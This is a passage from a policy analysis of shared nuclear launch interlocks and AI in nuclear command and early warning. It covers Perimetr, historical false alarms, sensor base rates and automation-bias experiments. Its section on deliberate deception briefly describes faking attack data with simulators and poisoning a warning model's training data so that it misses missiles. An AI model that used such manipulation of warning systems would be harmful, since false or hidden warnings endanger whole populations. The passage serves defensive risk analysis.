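These calculations cover only accidental faults. The owner of the weapons might deliberately try to cause a fault that opens the interlock, so the partners need to be able to examine the software closely. This favours a fixed program. Software errors can be very hard to foresee. In 2007, eight F-22 fighters lost their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line. But Horowitz and colleagues also point out that NASA almost eliminated errors in the space shuttle's software. It had teams of engineers working on about 500,000 lines of code, compared with more than 20 million for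 the F-35 fighter. A program that only counts authenticated votes could be much shorter than the shuttle's, and each partner's engineers could read all of it.

A learned model would be useful in an interlock only if the designers wanted it to judge something a vote counter cannot. It might look for signs that a leader was voting at gunpoint, or that the attack cited in a launch request had never happened. But if the model could block a launch on those grounds, it would in effect be a sixth voter with a veto, and an enemy could try to trigger that veto during a real attack. It would be safer to send the model's warnings to the human voters as advice.

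### Perimetr, the nearest deployed case

Perimetr, the Soviet last-resort system, is the closest any state is known to have come to an automated arbiter. It went on duty in 1985, according to a West Hawaii Today (2012) article on Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on it. The article describes the system as "partially automatic", although its popular name, the Dead Hand, suggests a machine that fires by itself.

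*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the most careful account. In peacetime the Soviet combat systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning network reported an attack, the leadership could send a preliminary command, which enabled the systems to transmit a launch order but did not itself order a launch. The command also authorised at least one reserve command post to give the order, but only if it had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were gone. Perimetr added command missiles that could send the order directly to the silos, bypassing everyone in between.

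Accounts differ on what would have happened in the reserve post once all the conditions held. According to Horowitz and colleagues, who drew on press reports and interviews with former Soviet officers, sensors monitored light, radiation, ground shaking and pressure. If they detected an explosion, the system checked its links to the General Staff. Unless an order to halt arrived within a set period, between about 15 minutes and an hour, authority passed to duty officers in a bunker, who still had to launch the command missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 article in *Wired*, describes a single man with a launch button. Some former officials told interviewers that the Soviet Union had studied a dead hand but never deployed one, although it is unclear whether they meant Perimetr or only a fully automatic version of it.

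Podvig's evidence, which includes documents as well as recollections, shows that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that the leadership would switch on during a crisis after warning the enemy. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way. So Perimetr probably determined whether a launch was permitted, and officers had to carry it out. But nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom those officers had. If their instructions were to fire whenever the listed conditions held, they would have added little beyond the chance that they might disobey.

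Perimetr, also known as the Dead Hand, hasn't started a war in four decades, but this is weak evidence that its sensors are reliable, because a false reading cannot lead to a launch unless the leadership has sent the preliminary command. RAND, an American research institute, still counts a false indication of attack from the system among three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

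The Soviet reason for building Perimetr is more relevant to a shared system. According to former officers, it was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who could wait out an ambiguous warning knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. That also explains why the Soviet Union kept Perimetr secret, even though it would have been a better deterrent if the Americans had known about it. Partners who have to vote would also need to wait, and an arbiter that released the lock after confirmed explosions might make waiting bearable.

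However, Perimetr increases the number of people who can launch, because it gives a few officers a power that only the leadership had before. An arbiter in a shared system would return sole control to the owner, and anyone who could fake the explosions or cut the right cables could trigger this. The sensors and their cables would therefore need as much protection as the launch codes.

### The pull towards automation

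In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* in the online magazine War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between warning and impact so much that a president might be unable to respond. One remedy they proposed was an AI system with responses decided in advance, which "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" fast enough to keep up. Such a system would be an executor in the terms used here, and it would act earlier than Perimetr, while the leadership might still be alive.

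Shanahan, who was then running the Pentagon's AI centre, said publicly the following month that he had read the article and that his answer was no. Luke O'Brien replied in the same magazine that the United States should still not pursue a dead hand. The United States had another way to deal with the problem, because its submarines can survive a surprise attack and wait for orders. It also once kept rockets that could broadcast launch orders after an attack, much as Perimetr's do, but The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explains that someone had to make an active decision to use them.

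AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) goes further and argues that no government will ever delegate a launch, because there is no data from nuclear wars to train a model on and political leaders, especially autocrats, don't hand their most important decision to anyone. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is good evidence that governments won't adopt an executor in peacetime. It is less convincing about arbiters, because Soviet leaders guarded their power as closely as any and still approved one.

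Experiments suggest that fear of losing contact with nuclear forces can lead people to delegate or automate launch decisions. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a crisis wargame with 580 players. The game varied whether a team's own nuclear command system had a weakness that hackers could exploit, and whether the team had a way into the enemy's. Teams that knew of a weakness in their own system did not rush to fire first, but some delegated launch authority in advance or automated the launch so that the enemy could not paralyse them. Schneider and her colleagues were more worried that players with a way into the enemy's system became overconfident and attacked its nuclear forces more aggressively.

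Wargame players risk nothing, and a real cabinet would have officers in the room objecting to automation, but the result should still worry anyone designing a shared lock. Requiring foreign consent adds communication links between capitals that an enemy could cut, which increases the fear that led those players to automate. Horowitz and colleagues likewise expect the states least confident in their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation. A country with a small and vulnerable arsenal might join a shared system and then quietly build its own Perimetr in case its partners did not answer.

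A government might also automate to frighten its opponents. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this in *Out of the Loop* with survey experiments on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear use. They could find the threat more credible, and become more willing to back down, when an automated system rather than people would decide whether to launch. The reasoning is that a leader who can no longer stop the launch cannot be bluffing, like a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel.

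Survey answers can differ from decisions in a war, and the researchers told respondents that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to prove it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green pointed out in their 2019 paper that the automation is in software, which is hard to demonstrate. A state that automated its launch but could not show it would have given up control without convincing its rivals that it had. The same problem applies to a shared interlock, which prevents a government from launching but reassures rivals only if they can see that it works.

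### What governments have promised

Governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, quoted in Greene (2023), *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In a paper for the NPT review conference that year, the United States, Britain and France similarly promised to keep people in control of every action critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons.

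The United States then tried to get other countries to endorse the same sentence in its 2023 declaration on military AI, but had to drop it. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials from non-nuclear states objected in private because they feared that insisting on human control might make human decisions to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

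In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that this covers only the decision and leaves both countries free to use AI elsewhere in nuclear command. Also in 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI must not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. AI Frontiers identifies the provision as Section 1638 of the annual defence act and counts it among laws that prohibit autonomous nuclear decisions, but the wording quoted in Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) is a statement of policy. A 2023 bill would have gone further by barring federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

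On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, which urges nuclear states to publish policies on AI in their command systems. The policies should affirm that these systems will remain under human control and oversight and will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". In July 2026 Nobel laureates and other experts meeting near Rome adopted the non-binding Rome Declaration (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, *Humanity at the Threshold*, 2026). It states that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch, and calls for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command.

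The latest promise is only oral. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention nuclear weapons. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

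Russia had no clear official position on AI in nuclear command as late as October 2025. The head of its missile forces had said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", which does not rule out doing so later. In May 2026 Russia told the NPT review conference that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" and called this approach an immutable constant. Su and colleagues also list India, Israel and North Korea as states without a clear official view.

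All these promises are easy to withdraw. Greene points out that the American one rests partly on the belief that no rival is building autonomous nuclear weapons, and could lapse if that belief changed. None of the promises rules out unilateral launch either, because a president who orders a first strike without consulting anybody is a human in the loop.

### Firebreaks

Some arms control advocates want command systems to enforce the promises automatically. In his July 2026 speech, Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, proposed that nuclear states build automated "tripwires" or "firebreaks" into these systems to block any action that leads to nuclear use or escalation unless a person approves it. For example, he said that AI that helps with early warning should have no physical connection to the launch system, and that no AI-assisted software should choose nuclear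 targets, whether in advance or during a war.

Separating warning from launch is the clearest part of the proposal and needs no AI. It would stop a false alarm from setting off a launch directly, though a president could still order one in response to the alarm. The firebreak is less well defined. Kimball does not explain how a program would recognise an action that leads to escalation. In a conventional war, this might be an attack on a radar that also serves nuclear forces. He also leaves open what counts as approval, who may override the device and how another country could tell that it was there. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026), he suggested that the nuclear states hold technical talks on firebreaks, which is reasonable for an idea at this stage.

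At a 2024 summit in Seoul, large technology companies promised to develop a way of shutting down AI systems whose risks became intolerable. Su and colleagues at SIPRI think a similar mechanism could act as a fail-safe in the nuclear domain, but they don't specify which nuclear systems it would shut down or who would control it.

Both proposals would leave one leader free to launch, since one person's approval is enough. But a firebreak that waits for a human's approval is similar to a shared interlock that waits for approval from several governments, so a state that had installed and tested the first would have solved some of the engineering for the second. Moving from one to the other would still be an enormous political step.

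### Whether a machine that only blocks would break the promises

The answer depends on whether the machine counts human votes or makes its own assessment of the launch. The table applies each promise to both kinds of interlock. Its entries are interpretations of short texts that were not written with a shared interlock in mind.

| Promise | What people must control | Interlock that counts votes | Interlock that judges the launch |
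|---|---|---|---|
| US review and US–UK–French paper, 2022 | Every critical action in informing and carrying out the decision | Probably complies | Probably a breach |
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Complies | Arguable |
| US law, 2024 | Carrying out the president's decisions, through positive human action | Complies | Probably complies, since people must still act |
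| UN resolution, 2025 | AI in nuclear command, which must not start a decision on use | Complies if people can inspect and correct it | Starts nothing, but human control is doubtful |
| Rome Declaration, 2026 | The final decision to launch, with "meaningful human control" | Complies | Doubtful |
| US–China understanding, 2026 | The launch of major military operations | Complies | Complies |

The 2022 wording is the most demanding because it covers carrying out a decision as well as making it. Suppose an enemy has destroyed several of a member's cities. The member's leader and enough of the partners vote to retaliate, but a fault in the machine keeps the weapons locked. Retaliation fails although no person decided against it, and if the enemy caused the fault, the enemy has more control over the weapons than their owner does. On this view, human control means being able both to launch the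 weapons and to withhold them, so a machine that can block a proper order removes human control as much as one that can fire without an order. The 2022 paper also refers to "sovereign" decisions, and a government hostile to the arrangement could argue that a foreign veto breaks the promise even if people cast it.

Permissive action links are a good reply to the general argument. They block launches automatically, yet hardly anyone thinks they have taken nuclear weapons out of human hands, because the lock opens when a person enters the right code. A vote counter is the same kind of device with a stricter condition for unlocking. Kimball, who wants strict human control, is himself asking for automated equipment that blocks launches. A wrongful refusal can also sometimes be corrected an hour later, unlike a wrongful launch.

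Letting the machine refuse a launch works only if people can correct the refusal. In debates on autonomous weapons, many governments treat the power to intervene as the test of human control, and a 2024 UN report lists the ability to interrupt or deactivate a system among the things its operators need. Switching off is the safe choice for a drone that attacks by itself, but it could be dangerous for an interlock. If the weapon's owner can switch off the interlock and is left with an unlocked weapon, unilateral launch is possible again.

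The designers could avoid this by keeping the weapon locked when the machine is off and giving the partners another way to unlock it that requires the same consents. With divided codes, if the vote counter failed, each government could send its share of the code by a different route, and officers at the weapon could enter the shares by hand. A malfunction would then delay a launch by hours instead of disabling the deterrent, although that may be too long for land-based missiles under attack, and a submarine might be hard to reach at all. The second route would need guarding as carefully as the first.

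No such remedy exists for a learned model that judges whether a launch is justified. If the governments can outvote the model, its refusal is advisory and can only delay a launch, but if they can't, nobody controls the weapons when the model is wrong.

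## Giving the machine warning data it can rely on

A lock that opens automatically after a confirmed attack depends entirely on its sensors. A program that only counts votes needs no sensor data itself, but governments voting during an attack would mostly be looking at the same data. False alarms go back to at least 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. The best-documented cases show which mistakes a shared system would have to catch and how long people took to catch them.

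### Satellites, radars and conferences

The United States checks satellite warnings against radar, a practice known as dual phenomenology. This is useful because the two kinds of sensor give false alarms for different reasons. US Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the satellites compare any suspicious heat source with the heat patterns of earlier Soviet launches. A hot spot on the ground may match one of these patterns, but it will not show up on radar as an object flying towards the United States.

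Warning satellites have to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also pick up many harmless events. When something looked odd, duty officers at the four main command posts held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, more senior officers joined them in a threat assessment conference. The president would have joined at the next stage, a missile attack conference.

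| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 (3 by GAO's count) |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

None of the 147 possible threats was an attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists one more threat assessment conference than the senators do because it includes an alarm on 6 June 1980. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the response below that level, so the senators' count is probably right.

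Both reports agree on four conferences, two of which were caused by real objects. In October 1979 a radar mistook part of an old rocket falling out of orbit for a submarine missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. The other two conferences followed errors in NORAD's computers.

### Errors behind the sensors: 1979 and 1980

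On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Software that NORAD used to test its computers with a simulated attack had somehow reached the live display. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. Within 60 seconds, officers at other command posts noticed that something was wrong. The satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on NORAD's display.

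Brown wrote that officers had judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting up to NORAD's formal assessment. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. Gates writes that National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was one minute from telephoning President Carter about a reported 2,200 incoming missiles when he heard that other warning systems showed nothing. He attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which suggests it happened in November 1979, but the time of night would also fit an alarm on 3 June 1980 that began at 2:26 a.m.

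NORAD never found out exactly how the test data had reached the live system. In a 1980 letter held by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was turned down for lack of funds. After the false alarm, it got a separate test facility, which cost $16 million, according to GAO.

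A faulty 46-cent chip apparently caused the false alarms of 1980. NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some zeros with 2s. On 28 May the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. On 3 June it showed two missiles, then 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that in less than two minutes the command had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines.

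NORAD's own screen received data by another route and showed nothing unusual, so NORAD could not see the problem. The other command posts concluded within minutes that the warning was false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts had different totals. But the threat assessment conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display. Engineers then installed a program to catch the error, but it didn't work when the fault came back on 6 June. The bomber crews started their engines again and stayed on alert until 17 minutes after that day's first false display.

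In both years the sensors gave correct readings, but the computers behind them produced false warnings. A lock that took its data directly from the satellites and radars would have stayed shut, but one that relied on NORAD's processed warnings or on the messages to the other command posts might have opened.

### Errors in reading real signals: 1983 and 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the new Soviet warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructed the probable cause. The satellite on duty viewed the American missile fields at a very shallow angle, which was supposed to reduce the sunlight reaching its sensors. But near the equinox the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into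 the sensors. As different clouds caught the light, the computer reported more launches.

According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of checking satellite warnings, decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false. He doubted that anyone would start a war with five missiles, and Physics Today adds that the ground radars showed nothing. But he couldn't relax until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would have landed.

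On his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig disputes the many accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, where at least three more command centres would have assessed it. If all of them had believed it, the leadership might have issued the preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate, but the missiles would have stayed in their silos until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. The incident therefore seems to support waiting for explosions before retaliating, and looks less like a narrow escape. Podvig still thinks Petrov deserves praise, because nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the alarm.

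The following year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that reflections could not cause false alarms from both satellites at once.

On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its flight resembled that of an American Trident II submarine missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). One missile from a submarine in those waters could have dropped eight warheads on Moscow within 15 minutes (Scientific American, 1997). The alert reached President Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase.

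Norway had announced the launch by letter. The letter may have got lost in the Russian bureaucracy, but *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2005) suggests that officials may instead have registered it without noticing how large the rocket would be. More than 600 smaller rockets had flown from the same site.

Accounts differ on how serious the incident was and how long it lasted. The Jamestown Foundation mentions reports that Yeltsin was ready to authorise retaliation, and says the incident ended when the rocket fell near Spitsbergen, over 1,000 kilometres from Russia. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) says that officials in Moscow quickly realised their mistake.

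The Norwegian rocket is the hardest of these cases for an automated lock. The rocket was real, so a satellite that saw it would have confirmed the radar's report. Agreement between two kinds of sensor can show that something is flying, but not who launched it or what it carries.

### How much an alarm proves

When attacks are very rare, even an excellent sensor will raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose an attack has a one-in-a-million chance on any given day, and a sensor detects 99.9 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. In a million days there would be about one attack and 100 false alarms, so the probability that an alarm means an attack is 0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 100), or about 1 per cent.

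If the system has a second sensor of the same quality and acts only when both raise an alarm, the two will both catch a real attack with probability 0.998. If their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, or 0.01 times in a million days. A double alarm then means an attack with probability 0.998 ÷ (0.998 + 0.01), or about 99 per cent.

This improvement depends almost entirely on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. If half of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the other sensor, there will still be about 50 double false alarms in a million days, and only 2 per cent of double alarms will signal a real attack.

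| Evidence (illustrative figures) | False alarms in a million days | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth as many false alarms | 10 | 9% |
| Two sensors, half of false alarms shared | 50 | 2% |
| Two sensors, one in a hundred false alarms shared | 1 | 50% |
| Two sensors, fully independent | 0.01 | 99% |

If one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both sensors, a double alarm is as likely to be false as real. A rocket that isn't part of an attack is one such cause, because every working sensor detects it. A fault in the computers that combine the sensor data is another.

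The likelihood that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If the daily chance of an attack rose to one in a thousand during a crisis, an alarm from a single sensor would be real about 91 per cent of the time. Taking the alarm much more seriously would be reasonable, even though the sensor was no better than before. But one alarm in eleven would still be false, which is far too many for a lock that releases nuclear weapons.

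One false alarm in 10,000 days, or about 27 years, is an optimistic assumption, given that the American system required four threat assessment conferences in less than two years. People could settle those cases by asking questions, but an automatic lock would need a rule for each case in advance.

### What machine learning can add

The United States already uses rule-based AI to combine early-warning data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop with 30 specialists. General Anthony Cotton, commander of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command also plans to use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Shanahan quotes him as adding that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

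*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several possible uses of software for checking missile warnings. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of earlier launches, or check for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor.

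These uses are sensible, but the worked example shows that their benefit is limited. Software that eliminated nine out of ten false alarms from one sensor would raise the probability that an alarm is real from 1 per cent to 9 per cent, far less than a second independent sensor would. Using one model to interpret both the satellite and the radar data could even do harm, because its mistakes would affect both. Separate models for each sensor, with a simple fixed rule to combine their results, would avoid some of that risk. Some errors can be caught without machine learning. After June 1980, for example, NORAD added a program that checked whether each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it.

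The lack of real attack data is a more basic problem. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, warns that a model trained on other kinds of crisis may miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. Satellites have recorded many missile tests, so a model can learn what a launch looks like, but there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack. Developers can simulate one, but the model will then learn their assumptions about how an enemy would attack, and it would also be hard to prove that the model works.

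A model trained on peacetime data may also perform poorly in a crisis, when conventional missiles might be flying, an enemy might be jamming radars, and some sensors might already be damaged. It could dismiss the first signs of an attack if it had learned to treat unusual readings as faults, or raise an alarm over ordinary military preparations if it had learned to treat them as threats.

False alarms, unlike real nuclear attacks, have produced plenty of data. Forden and his colleagues noted in 2000 that Russia had collected more than 15 years of data on natural events that its satellites might confuse with launches. Machine learning is therefore better suited to helping people recognise a familiar kind of false alarm than to certifying that an attack is real. It may still fail on something new, as Soviet software did in 1983 when it mistook sunlit clouds for missile launches.

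Messmer hopes that better warning would give leaders more time to decide. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that fast machine analysis would instead encourage people to decide faster. They also said that governments can gain time in other ways, such as changing their nuclear doctrine. Nobody at the workshop knew of any American standard for comparing these options with AI.

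### Deliberate deception

The base-rate calculation treats false alarms as accidents, but some people would have reasons to cause one deliberately. In a shared system, the owner of the weapons could free them from its partners' control by making the lock register an attack that had not happened. The 1979 incident suggests that faking an attack would require little new technology, because the American military already had software that simulated a mass attack, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell the simulation from a real attack. Podvig mentions that the Soviet Union apparently had its own accident with a training tape in the 1970s.

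An outside enemy might want to fake an attack to provoke a war between two other countries, or to hide a real attack by making the sensors look unreliable. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who had handled the stray data so well in June 1980 could have coped if a real attack had followed it. Brown similarly worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a genuine one.

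AI adds more ways to deceive a warning system, such as corrupting a model's training data so that the model fails to detect certain missiles. Shanahan warns that an error or a manipulated input in one system could spread to connected systems, and that forged audio or video of political leaders could distort how officials interpret a warning.

The one-time authentication codes described earlier would let the lock check that a reading came from a particular sensor and that nobody had altered it in transit. They would not prove that the sensor had detected a missile, because its operator could connect a simulator to its input. The partners would therefore do better to ignore the owner's sensors and release the lock only if at least two other members send matching reports. Explosions would be easier to confirm than launches, since instruments in many countries can detect a nuclear explosion from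 far away.

### Whether the partners could share one warning picture

In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin signed the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) on a Joint Data Exchange Center. The United States and Russia would use the center to share notices of missile launches and some of their early-warning data, to reduce the danger from false warnings. The Clinton Library describes the plan as a permanent joint military operation. A second agreement that December set out how the launch notices would work.

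The centre never opened. Pentagon official Philip Jamison said, in remarks reported by Fox News, that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction work. He thought testing could start at the end of 2002 if the two governments settled these points within two months. They were still discussing liability in June 2008, according to the State Department cable *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008).

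Taxes and liability are minor issues compared with the risk of an accidental nuclear war, yet they blocked the centre for so long that neither government seems to have considered it urgent. A shared launch system would raise the same legal questions in several countries, along with much harder ones about secrecy.

Even so, the centre would have been useful in a case like the Norwegian rocket. An American officer in Moscow could have explained what the rocket was within minutes, and the Russians could have compared the American data with their own. But if Russia's radars had shown missiles coming from the United States, American data showing no missiles would not have reassured the Russians, because a government that had launched an attack would want to hide it.

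In a shared launch system, the partners would have more reason to doubt the owner's data when it showed an attack than when it showed nothing, since the owner might want the lock to open.

If all the governments used the same warning data, any error in it would also reach all of them. NORAD is a joint command of the United States and Canada, and in 1979 its computers automatically sent a false warning to command centres in both countries and in Britain. A vote among the three governments would have added little protection if each had relied on NORAD's display.

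Partners should share raw readings from their satellites and radars, send them over separate links, and let each government analyse them with its own software. This would be expensive, and owners of warning satellites might refuse because raw data can reveal what the satellites cannot detect. Members without satellites would still depend on other countries' readings for the first warning of a launch. If the lock opened only after nuclear explosions, those members could check the evidence with much cheaper instruments of their own.

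## Keeping human approval independent of the machine

Human approval adds little safety if the people who give it simply follow the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or its silence, over other evidence. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a launch because software has mistaken a research rocket for a missile. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as the lack of radar confirmation for a satellite warning. People also sometimes ignore good advice from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A leader might, for example, dismiss software that had correctly recognised a false alarm.

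### Experiments on students, civilians and soldiers

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid that alerted them when a gauge or map needed a response. The aid failed to flag six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while those without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have revealed the mistake.

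These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. Asking officials how much they trust a machine may therefore reveal little about how often they would follow it.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the results as a warning about modern cockpits. But students who had the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it. The task resembles watch duty in a warning centre more than a president's decision, and the students had nothing at stake.

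A second experiment by Skitka's group is more worrying for anyone who relies on several people to approve a launch. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members had to monitor the instruments, and the pairs made just as many errors of both kinds. The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, so a less busy partner might have helped more, but officers in a crisis would be busy too.

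Later studies used a military task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and changed their answer 23 per cent of the time.

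People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to follow it. The predicted rate of switching to the AI's answer was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Many heads of government probably belong in the middle, since they use AI without knowing much about how it fails. However, switching is not always a mistake, and nobody in the survey faced consequences for a wrong answer.

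*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. The cadets did better. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians. The experiment did not test errors of omission, which matter at least as much to an officer watching for missiles.

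The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than bias. That figure looks unreliable. The comparison covers 516 trials by cadets, about as many as one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as rejecting correct advice.

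Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes experiments with a close replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 participants, all Israeli military personnel, tended to distrust the system's advice, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. A Carnegie Endowment account (2026) of what seems to be the same research reports no automation bias but warns against reading too much into one study.

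These participants were much closer to real decision-makers than students are, and their caution about large numbers of deaths is encouraging. But an officer who rejects a strike on a suspected militant usually loses only an opportunity, while a leader who rejects a true warning of nuclear attack may lose part of the country's missile force, so doing nothing can also look dangerous.

Skitka tested how the risks of doing nothing affect people's choices. In one imaginary case, 61 students ran a nuclear power plant whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. Students tended to choose a shutdown whichever source recommended it, and this tendency was stronger when failing to act could release radioactivity. They gave too little weight to which source was more reliable. Shutting down a reactor is the cautious choice, unlike launching a missile, but a leader who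 fears losing the country's deterrent may be similarly inclined to act.

### The closest experiment to a launch decision

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis that put people in a position much like that of Petrov, the Soviet officer who had to judge a false satellite warning in 1983. The 113 participants, most without relevant expertise, went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw what they believed was an AI's assessment of the same indicators.

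After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not look very alarming, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched nuclear weapons. The rate was 8.8 per cent among those without an AI and 9.1 per cent among those who had seen the AI fail badly in an earlier crisis.

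The groups were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The percentages fit 11 people out of 35, 3 out of 34 and 4 out of 44. No group received the same advice from a human expert, and participants might have followed any confident adviser. The AI was also simulated, as it was in about a third of the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

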